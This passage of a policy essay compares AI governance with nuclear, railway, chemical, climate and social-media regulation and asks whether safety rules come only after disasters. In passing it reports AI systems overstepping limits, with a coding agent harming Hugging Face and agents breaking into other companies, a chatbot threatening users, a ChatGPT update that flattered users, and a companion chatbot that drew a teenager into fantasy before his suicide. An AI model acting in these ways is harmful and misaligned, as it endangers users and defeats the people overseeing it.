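The American and Chinese governments have some leverage over everyone else. American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to another essay in Foreign Affairs. The two governments have much less leverage over each other. The United States could threaten South Korea with the loss of American protection, but it has no such threat to make to China.

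Most countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* says about two dozen countries keep some ability to make one as a hedge, and even poor countries could succeed if they were willing to make the sacrifices. Far fewer countries will decide they don't want AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear framework raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for each sector. AI also has no clear threshold like the first working bomb, before which a weapons program gives a country little. A country gains something from every slightly better model, so negotiators have no obvious point at which to tell it to stop.

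### What defenders of the comparison still want from it

Few defenders of the nuclear comparison claim that governments can copy nuclear institutions directly. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, wants a period of hard strategic thinking like the one that followed the bomb. In 1957 Henry Kissinger argued that threats of all-out nuclear war were too dangerous to be believable, and strategists spent years looking for a better strategy. Ferguson thinks AI now needs both a doctrine and arms control, and has neither. A paper on OpenAI's website similarly calls the early Cold War perhaps the closest analogue, because governments had to create new fields of study and bring political leaders and technical experts together. It accepts that those governments also had close calls and a great deal of luck.

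The two camps overlap. Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst, wrote one of the background papers when the Federation of American Scientists (2026) gathered experts to discuss how lessons from the nuclear age could apply to AI. He also hosted *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), a podcast episode on what people can't learn about AI from nuclear experience. LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent and harder than creating an international framework.

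Verification is probably where nuclear history is most useful. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) opens with the test-ban talks of early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They never agreed on a number. Instead, that summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal. The precedent suggests that rivals can agree to limit what they can verify, even if it isn't what worries them most. For AI, that might mean limiting the size of data centres, which satellites can see, before limiting what a model can do.

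Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic, and argue that independent auditors could check whether companies follow limits on how they develop and release AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They stress how much power AI could give a state, which would make any agreement tempting to break. But this argument is much weaker against agreements that can be verified.

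### Who built the bomb, and who builds AI

Private companies helped build the atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plants and everything they made. General Leslie Groves of the US Army directed the project and answered to the secretary of war, who answered to the president. Few members of Congress knew what they were funding. Harry Truman got his first full briefing 13 days after he became president.

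| | Manhattan Project | Leading American AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The federal government | Investors, lenders and customers |
| Who owns the result | The federal government | The company |
| Who decides how people use it | The president | The company's leaders, then each customer |
| What stays secret | Almost everything, including the project's existence | Weights and training methods, but not the product |
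| Main pressure to hurry | War | Rivals, revenue and investors |

The project's $1.9 billion would be roughly $35 billion today. According to Foreign Affairs, American technology companies plan to spend trillions on chips, data centres and energy. They expect to recover that money from customers, so a company forgoes revenue while it withholds a model. The pressure to release models may increase as more AI companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed plans to do so in June 2026, and the editors' note above Ferguson's article said the sale could value the company at nearly $1 trillion. A public listing also gives the state some leverage, because American law requires listed companies to tell investors about serious risks to the business.

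The heads of AI companies have more power than J. Robert Oppenheimer had as director of the Los Alamos laboratory, though journalists often compare them to him. Oppenheimer worked for General Leslie Groves and could advise on the bomb but not authorize its use. In 1949 he and other advisers opposed building a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and in 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, can overrule his scientists, as Truman did, and can also decide when to sell what they build.

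a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, published by an investment firm with large stakes in AI, imagines the reverse of what happened in 1945. A private company called McBombalds has built the bomb and lets Washington use it only on conditions. Most readers will find this absurd, and will probably conclude that no company should dictate terms to an elected government. But the story relies on there being only one supplier. A government that dislikes one AI company's conditions can buy from another, and a company that sells to the public has to set some conditions or it will end up helping criminals.

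### The powers a government lacks, and those it keeps

The United States government doesn't own the leading AI models, can't order their release or withdrawal in the way it commands its weapons, and has no general power to classify them. After the Second World War, it took all these powers over nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissile material government property and treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it was created.

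Even the government's power to keep nuclear weapons information secret had limits. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* uses a 1979 case to examine what the secrecy law might mean for AI. The journalist Howard Morland had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing his article. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper published similar information. The law might apply to a chatbot that explained how to design a nuclear bomb, but it doesn't cover models that are dangerous in other ways.

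Chips are the main physical thing governments can still control. The US government is also a large customer, but it doesn't always use that position to make AI safer. Gibbons recounts that Anthropic lost its contract with the Department of Defense after refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and courts found the label unlawful.

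Legislation could do more. The Defense Production Act lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that made developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release, according to the editors' note above Ferguson's article. Companies can ignore this request with little consequence. Congress could make the review mandatory without taking over any company, so the government lacks such powers partly by political choice.

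### The White House accord as a test

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to NDTV Profit, no court can enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding".

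The accord shows that the government can bring competitors together, which matters because a company is more willing to slow down if its rivals do too. But it gives no one the power to enter a laboratory, stop a release or impose a fine. A company that breaks its word might face a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against firms that mislead the public, depending on exactly what the company promised.

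The accord will have passed a real test if a signatory delays a profitable model because its auditor objected, and the other signatories don't rush to take its customers. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't count because it came before the accord, with Reuters reporting it the day before the signing. Still, it suggests that companies sometimes hold back without being ordered to, at least after a bad summer.

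### Railways, chemicals and reactors as precedents for private industry

Voluntary arrangements sometimes become law. Private companies built Britain's railways and competed fiercely. In 1840 Parliament appointed inspectors who could examine a new line but could not stop it from opening. Two years later Parliament let the government postpone the opening of a line that an inspector thought dangerous. Change was much slower on lines already in use. Inspectors recommended better signals and brakes for decades, and many companies installed them, but others refused. Parliament made them compulsory on passenger lines only in 1889, after a crash at Armagh in Ireland. If AI follows the railways, early review under the June order could become compulsory fairly soon, but rules for models already on sale may take much longer.

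Chemical regulation shows why the details of a review matter. Under a 1976 American law, a company had to notify the government 90 days before making a new chemical. If officials didn't act in time, the company could go ahead. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without any new testing. In 2016 Congress changed the law so that officials must decide whether a new chemical is safe before anyone can sell it. A 30-day review of AI models raises the same question of whether a company can go ahead if officials haven't decided by the deadline.

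The chemical industry also offers a better precedent than the International Atomic Energy Agency for sending international inspectors into private companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit commercial plants under rules that let companies protect their trade secrets. The main American chemical industry association supported the treaty. But the inspectors work from a list of chemicals and measure quantities, and nobody has an equivalent list for AI.

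Nuclear power belongs with these industries more than with the bomb. Since 1954, private American companies have been able to own reactors if they get a licence, and they must show that a reactor is safe before running it. Some works in Hatz's newest group propose the same for AI, with developers proving that certain risks are below a set limit. Others propose copying nuclear liability law, which makes operators carry insurance and caps what they owe after an accident. Licensing would suit an industry run by companies, but AI developers would have to rely on tests to show safety, whereas engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave.

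Railways and chemicals are weaker precedents for the size of the danger. A train crash kills people on or near the train, so Parliament could learn from one accident at a time. A railway company also couldn't move its track abroad to avoid inspection. An American AI company would struggle to move its data centres too, but its customers could switch to a foreign model within hours.

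## The climate and social-media comparisons

People who see AI more as a harmful industry than as a weapon tend to compare it to fossil fuels or social media. They cite climate change mainly as a precedent for institutions and treaties, and social media as a warning about acting too late.

### A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC

The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review what scientists knew about the climate. Scientists in three working groups assess the published literature, and the panel does no research of its own. Government representatives then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading AI conference learn from this process.

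The case for an international scientific assessment of AI is that governments are more likely to act together if they agree on the facts. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition for progress" on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites that view while arguing for a treaty, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already proposed a similar expert commission. "Necessary" is a little strong. A good theory from 1974 was enough for governments to start limiting ozone-destroying chemicals through the Montreal Protocol, which they signed in September 1987. An international panel of scientists did not attribute the hole over Antarctica to those chemicals until months later.

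An IPCC for AI would be useful, because the research is scattered and a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later. But an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. A seven-year assessment finished in February 2026 would have begun when the best-known language model was GPT-2, which struggled to keep a story consistent for a page. Climate scientists can also use public measurements from satellites and weather stations, whereas AI companies own much of the newest data about AI. And governments can weaken what they approve. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants liked the IPCC model but noted that governments with an interest in low estimates had pressured the IPCC. They expected AI developers to have similar motives.

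The two existing AI panels have copied only part of the IPCC's model. The International AI Safety Report began after a 2023 summit in Britain, and its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired it. Like the IPCC, it summarises existing research, makes no policy recommendations and has an advisory panel nominated by governments, but it gives those governments no veto. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but that the writers had full discretion over the content. The report also comes out about once a year and can use work that hasn't been peer reviewed. It considers a plateau, continued growth and dramatic acceleration all plausible for AI progress to 2030, an honest assessment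 that gives a finance ministry little basis for planning.

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 experts for three years, and they serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is close to the IPCC's motto. The panel finished that report about three months after first meeting, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel can't assess military AI, because the General Assembly limited it to civilian uses.

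Pouget and colleagues had instead recommended that the UN run a slow process in which governments helped write the report, while another body produced a fast, independent one. There are now two fast, independent reports, with Bengio chairing one and co-chairing the other, and no process in which governments negotiate the wording. The lack of negotiation protects the science from political pressure, but negotiation is what makes IPCC findings hard for governments to disown. Avoiding prescription has also proved difficult. The UN panel's report names "the most urgent governance shift required", and at its launch Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

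### Measured carbon and disputed AI risk

Climate scientists can measure the cause of the problem. The air contained about 316 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 1959 and about 425 in 2024, compared with roughly 280 before industry. A standard formula gives the extra heat this traps, in watts per square metre, where C is the current concentration and C₀ the earlier one:

5.35 × ln(C/C₀) = 5.35 × ln(425/280) = 2.2

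Scientists have also tested their forecasts. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did once the team corrected for actual greenhouse gas emissions.

Nobody has a formula for converting an AI model's test scores into a probability of catastrophe, and researchers disagree about whether and how one could happen. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. These estimates are opinions, with no record of past forecasts to support them. The risks also differ in timing. Carbon dioxide builds up by two or three parts per million a year, so governments can roughly predict next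 decade's level, while AI models can gain a dangerous ability from one release to the next. Climate change may also bring abrupt shifts, but governments will have been able to measure the build-up of the gas that causes them.

Weak evidence about AI catastrophe does not prove that AI is safe, but it does mean that someone who says "the science is settled" about AI is claiming a confidence that climate scientists took decades to justify. The comparison with climate science is fairer for harms that investigators can already count, such as fraud and faked sexual images.

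### AI harm as an unpriced cost

Economists call pollution an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. The owner of a coal power station keeps the revenue while other people bear most of the damage from its emissions. Some AI risks work the same way. Suppose that releasing a model early is worth $50 million, both to the company and to society, but brings a one in 10,000 chance of an accident costing $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 million, so the release is a bad idea. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and releasing the model still earns it $40 million on average.

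Taxation, the usual remedy for pollution, is harder to apply to AI. Governments can tax carbon because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. The harm from computing power depends on its use, but a tax on it would charge a weather forecaster and a criminal at the same rate. Even the price of carbon is disputed. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage at $190 a tonne in 2023, while the first Trump administration had used figures of about $1 to $7.

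Liability fits AI better than a tax does. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages when a company's AI causes a small accident that could have been a huge one, so that the company pays while it still has the money. This would encourage caution about risks that produce small accidents first, but do little to prevent a catastrophe that came without them.

### Calling sceptics deniers

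Some advocates of regulation compare people who doubt AI risk to those who denied climate change. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that calls for more evidence before regulating AI resemble a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They ask readers to guess the sources of three similar statements: a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action by the physicist Fred Singer, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

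The statements do sound alike, but an honest scientist also asks for more evidence when there is little. The doubters were wrong in all four precedents, so a fair test would also include cases where doubters were right.

Denial also means rejecting existing evidence. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did nearly the opposite in 2023, when they signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many sceptics also have no AI company to protect. Casper and colleagues quote an article led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of such a disaster isn't meaningful. A year later Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani were all in the writing group of the International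 AI Safety Report, whereas the IPCC would be unlikely to have Singer write a report with climate scientists.

Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one group. Their criticism is stronger where companies control what others can learn. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Bommasani's article didn't list the company ties of five of its 17 authors, though it later added a note that several had unlisted affiliations. Casper and colleagues recommend regulation that produces evidence, for example by making companies document and disclose risks. Sceptics who sincerely want better evidence should like that policy, so calling them deniers is a poor way to get it adopted.

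### Despair and hope about treaties

People who think an AI treaty is hopeless often point to climate change. Fossil fuels now produce over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide a year than in 1990, two years before governments agreed the first climate treaty. Optimists can reply that expected warming has fallen. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the UN's environment agency expected 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming this century. By 2025 it expected 2.8 degrees under the policies then in place. Cheap solar power accounts for some of that drop.

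Neither comparison applies easily to AI, because AI involves fewer parties. The United States and China produce a little under half of the world's carbon dioxide, but their companies control most of the computing power for AI. A deal between the two countries would therefore cover most of the problem. But it would be harder to sign than a climate deal, because a country that limits its AI may fear military defeat, whereas one that cuts emissions risks losing some income.

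The Montreal Protocol offers more hope, because a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. But those companies could develop substitutes, and DuPont, the largest, came to support limits, whereas nobody is offering AI companies a safer product that does the same job.

### The argument that governments waited too long

The social-media comparison is a simpler argument that governments left the platforms alone until the damage was done and mustn't do the same with AI. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (2024), Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders say the biggest mistake with social media was "leaving it as an unregulated space". They list five features that AI shares with social media: advertising, surveillance, the rapid spread of content, the difficulty of switching to a rival, and monopoly. They write that "it's not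 too late" and recommend transparency rules, limits on advertising, stronger antitrust enforcement and publicly owned AI.

The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that had campaigned against social media's design, made the same move in 2023. In *The AI Dilemma*, the group says it recognised "familiar patterns", including "business models exploiting human vulnerabilities". In *The Issues*, it says it wants to expose the incentives behind both technologies "before their misalignment becomes irreversible". The group's policy manager also co-wrote an article praising a Senate hearing on AI at which Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress had failed on social media (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023).

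The argument has since become routine. In August 2025, 44 American attorneys general told AI companies that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs "did not do their job fast enough", and added, "Lesson learned." Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who warns of extinction, told a Canadian House of Commons committee that the early promises about social media had "turned out to be lies", according to openparliament.ca. The Digital Citizens Alliance calls its campaign "Fool Me Once". Sanders and Schneier returned to the comparison in December 2025 in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*.

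### Did social media harm young people?

The argument holds only if social media has done serious harm that earlier rules would have prevented. Researchers still disagree about the harm to young people's mental health.

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected that the analysis combined boys with girls, and social media with television. For girls and social media they found correlations as high as about 0.2, which would explain about 4 per cent of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). Neither figure shows whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more.

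Experiments are less prone to that problem, though most of their participants are adults. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about the same size, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed experiments lasting a day with ones lasting weeks.

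An effect of 0.085 standard deviations is small for one person but can matter for a population. Suppose symptoms follow a bell curve and 10 per cent of students have symptoms severe enough to need help. Worsening everyone's symptoms by that much raises the share to 11.6 per cent, or 16 more students in every thousand.

Official bodies have read this evidence differently. In 2023 the US surgeon general warned that teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. The same year, a National Academies committee concluded that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Social media probably does a small amount of harm on average and much worse harm to some users, such as victims of sexual blackmail. That could justify regulation, but it doesn't make social media the "weapon of mass destruction"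 that Schneier and Sanders call it. The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World* is more careful, since it admits that researchers are still studying the harm.

### What people knew at the time

Hindsight bias makes the missed chance to regulate social media early look clearer than it was. In 2006 American politicians' main worry about social media was sexual predators. That July the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries block social networks, but the Senate never passed it. Early regulation might have looked like that bill, which had nothing to do with ranking algorithms or body image. On Marketplace, an interviewer suggested that many of the harms had been harder to imagine at the start, and her guest, Sanders, agreed.

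Calling social media "unregulated" isn't quite accurate either. Section 230, a 1996 law, protected American websites from most lawsuits over what users posted, and a 1998 law restricted collecting data from children under 13. If Congress made a mistake, passing Section 230 was part of it.

The charge of delay is stronger for later years. By 2019 Facebook's researchers had told colleagues that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The company later said the figure referred to girls who already had such worries. Either way, the public learned of the research only in 2021, from Frances Haugen, a former employee. That delay is a reason to make AI companies disclose what they know, even if people disagree about how harmful social media was.

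### Advertising and content moderation

Schneier and Sanders put advertising first among AI's dangers because it rewards a platform for holding people's attention. Their prediction was a good one, as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. But AI companies also earn a great deal from subscriptions and from businesses. An advertiser pays for each extra minute someone scrolls, whereas an extra hour of chatting by a subscriber on a flat fee uses computing power and brings in no more money. A firm that pays for a coding agent wants the job finished quickly. Its agent may still do harm, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but not by trying to hold people's attention.

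Even for social media, advertising may explain less of the harm than people assume. Facebook reached those colleges before it had a news feed, so an algorithm designed to maximise clicks probably didn't cause the harm that Braghieri and colleagues found. They suspected the cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with one another.

Debates about social media also taught legislators to think about content moderation, which mostly means deciding which posts to remove. Removal is suited for faked videos but not for an agent that breaks into a company, or for a file of weights that thousands of people have downloaded, because it doesn't undo the harm. The United Nations panel wants governments to move "from content moderation to system architecture", meaning that they should regulate how companies design systems to target and persuade people. The European Union's law on large platforms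 already does some of this by making platforms assess the risks from their own design.

### Where the comparison holds

Companion chatbots are the closest match, because the company sells a relationship and gains when users keep coming back. The UN panel reports that at least 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and cites studies that found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions. It describes a mother's testimony to Congress that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an intense fantasy before his suicide, and had neither suggested professional help nor alerted anyone. The panel also cites evidence that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as talking to a person.

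Chatbots can become manipulative without any advertising. Developers train models partly on what users like, and users like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot flatter people and endorse bad ideas. The company blamed this behavior partly on giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Research on chatbots already faces the problem that slowed research on social media. In a four-week study of 981 people in 2025, MIT and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot more were lonelier at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have caused the heavier use.

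California regulated companion chatbots without waiting for an answer. Since January 2026, companies that run them must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. They must also remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that he feared would amount to a ban for minors. From July 2027, the companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, a kind of record that nobody has for Facebook's early years.

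## Whether safety rules come only after disasters

Many people expect governments to regulate AI seriously only after it causes a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. If this holds for AI, the first catastrophe will probably happen before there are rules that could have prevented it.

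### The standard cases

The usual evidence that safety rules come only after disasters is a list of disasters and the laws that followed. In the oldest American example, exploding steamboat boilers led to the first federal safety regulation.

| Disaster | Deaths | Date | Law | What the law changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat *Moselle* explodes | About 150 | April 1838 | Steamboat Act, July 1838 | Boiler inspections twice a year |
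| Series of steamboat explosions | 240 to 700, depending on the count | 1852 | Steamboat Act, August 1852 | Pressure tests for boilers, licences for engineers and pilots |
| *Titanic* sinks | About 1,500 | April 1912 | International convention, January 1914 | Lifeboat places for everyone, constant radio watch |
| Elixir sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine | 105 | September–October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | Evidence of safety before a new drug goes on sale |
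| Airliners collide over the Grand Canyon | 128 | June 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | One agency to manage civil and military air traffic |
| Thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects | Thousands of babies, nearly all outside the US | 1957–1961 | Drug Amendments, October 1962 | Evidence that a drug works, stricter rules for trials |

Some of these cases are more complicated than they look. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports over 700 deaths in the eight months before that law. But figures in Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, imply about 240 deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. The First World War stopped the *Titanic* convention from taking effect, though several countries adopted parts of it. Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act only after two more airliners collided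 with military jets in the spring of 1958.

### Policy windows and focusing events

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 account of how a problem that officials have known about for years can suddenly produce a law. Problems compete for attention, experts and campaigners work out solutions, and elections and public opinion change what politicians want. These three streams run mostly separately. When they come together, advocates have a short time, called a policy window, to get their proposal adopted.

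A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that can open such a window. Thomas Birkland's 1997 definition also requires that the event be fairly rare, that it do harm or suggest future harm to a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much effect one will have.

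A disaster is most likely to produce a law if people can see it, know what caused it and have already drafted a remedy. The Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster met all three conditions. In September 1937 a Tennessee company began selling the elixir, a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which treats streptococcal infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company tested the elixir's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which the law didn't require it to test. Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths in October, and the American Medical Association's laboratory soon identified the poison and warned the public by newspaper and radio.

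A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. It became law about eight months after the deaths, with a new section on untested drugs. Two other medicines, dinitrophenol and cinchophen, had already killed people, but Congress had still not passed the bill. Their victims probably attracted less attention because they fell ill over years instead of weeks.

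But the remedy that is ready may not fit the disaster. The 1962 amendments grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation of drug companies and their prices, and are best known for requiring proof that drugs work. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe, and Frances Kelsey had already used powers from the 1938 law to keep it off the American market. If AI follows this pattern, bills written before a disaster may shape the law more than the disaster's causes do.

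### The cases the table leaves out

The table includes only disasters that led to a law, so it can't show how often disasters fail to produce one. The steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, but a bill on high-pressure boilers soon failed in the House. After the *Helen McGregor* explosion killed about 60 people in 1830, the government paid for research into boilers, but a safety bill failed in 1832. DeLeo and colleagues write that school shootings also often get attention without changing policy, because opposing sides each promote their own account of the problem.

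Other disasters led to weak laws. The 1838 Steamboat Act gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler, and their only income was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues found no detectable effect on safety. The 1852 Act required an annual test at one and a half times working pressure, and over the next eight years explosions per mile travelled averaged more than 60 per cent below the level projected from the earlier trend. Better pumps and gauges, which spread around 1850, may explain some of the difference. Explosions per mile had also roughly halved between the late 1820s and the mid-1830s, before any federal safety law.

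A rule made after one disaster can contribute to another. An American law of March 1915, partly a response to the *Titanic*, required more lifeboats. That July the *Eastland*, an excursion ship with a history of instability, capsized in Chicago, killing 844 people. Its owners had recently added lifeboats and rafts, and the historian George Hilton argued that the extra weight finally tipped it over.

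Some rules have also come before any mass harm. After the Asilomar meeting of 1975, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the gene-splicing experiments discussed there, which had not caused any known disaster. It relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. The agency could enforce them by withholding grants, a threat that would matter much less to AI companies. In 1990 Britain banned growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, long before anyone could keep one alive that long. The EU's AI Act also came before any AI catastrophe.

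So safety rules do not come only after disasters. It is harder to tell how much a disaster raises the chance of a law. A fair sample would include every disaster above a certain size in the chosen industries and years, whether or not a law followed, and every safety law, whether or not a disaster came first. Researchers would then compare how often laws passed in the few years after a disaster with how often they passed at other times, and check separately whether each law reduced harm. Birkland's *After Disaster* does part of this by examining both successes and failures after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

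The comparison matters because some laws will follow disasters by chance. If disasters happen at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance that at least one occurs in the year before a law is:

1 − e^(−r)

If disasters happen at random and average two a year, a safety law has an 86 per cent chance of being passed within a year after one, even if legislators ignore them all. Boiler explosions killed people on the western rivers in every year from 1825 to 1860, so a steamboat law passed at any time in that period would have followed recent deaths.

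### Collingridge's dilemma

Legislators who act before a disaster have to guess what harm a technology will do. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s that considered road dust the most serious problem with cars.

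In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed to serious risks. They present California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes leading developers disclose how they manage risk, as a way to produce evidence for later rules.

AI fits the first half of Collingridge's dilemma well. California had to decide what counted as a reportable incident before anyone had seen agents break into another company, and the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold it chose. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the state should have adopted his stricter original bill.

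The second half fits AI less well because developers replace their leading models within months, so a new rule can soon apply to most of what people use. With cars, it took years for drivers to replace the ones they had. Published weights are an important exception because nobody can recall them. Businesses that come to rely on AI agents may also resist rules that make the agents slower or less capable.

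Companies that support AI regulation in general can still resist the powers that would restrict them most. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Anthropic has drafted its own bill, under which the government could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only if the model posed an imminent threat of over $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (Baker Botts, 2026, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*). The bill would also override some state laws.

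Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken. For AI, this supports requiring companies to report incidents and to be able to shut their systems down, and it counts against releasing the weights of a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

### Surviving and recognising the first disaster

Waiting for a disaster and then fixing its cause is a form of trial and error. It works only if the first disaster is survivable and people recognise what caused it.

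The elixir disaster could have been far worse. Inspectors and health officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made. If the recovered elixir had killed people at the same rate, about 4,300 would have died. Officials could do this because the medicine was a physical product and they could trace most of it through sales records. No search could recover every copy of a dangerous AI model in this way.

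A disaster can also take years to recognize. Thalidomide was on sale in Germany for four years before doctors publicly linked it to birth defects, even though the defects were unusual. An AI system that gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people might cause more deaths than the elixir did without anyone noticing a pattern.

Even a clear warning from a small accident helps only if a good rule follows soon enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a smaller accident reveals the danger first. If legislators fix the problem in eight months, as with the elixir, the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is about 0.7 per cent. If they take 28 years, the time between the first steamboat bill and the 1852 Act, the chance is about 25 per cent.

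### The response to the incidents of 2026

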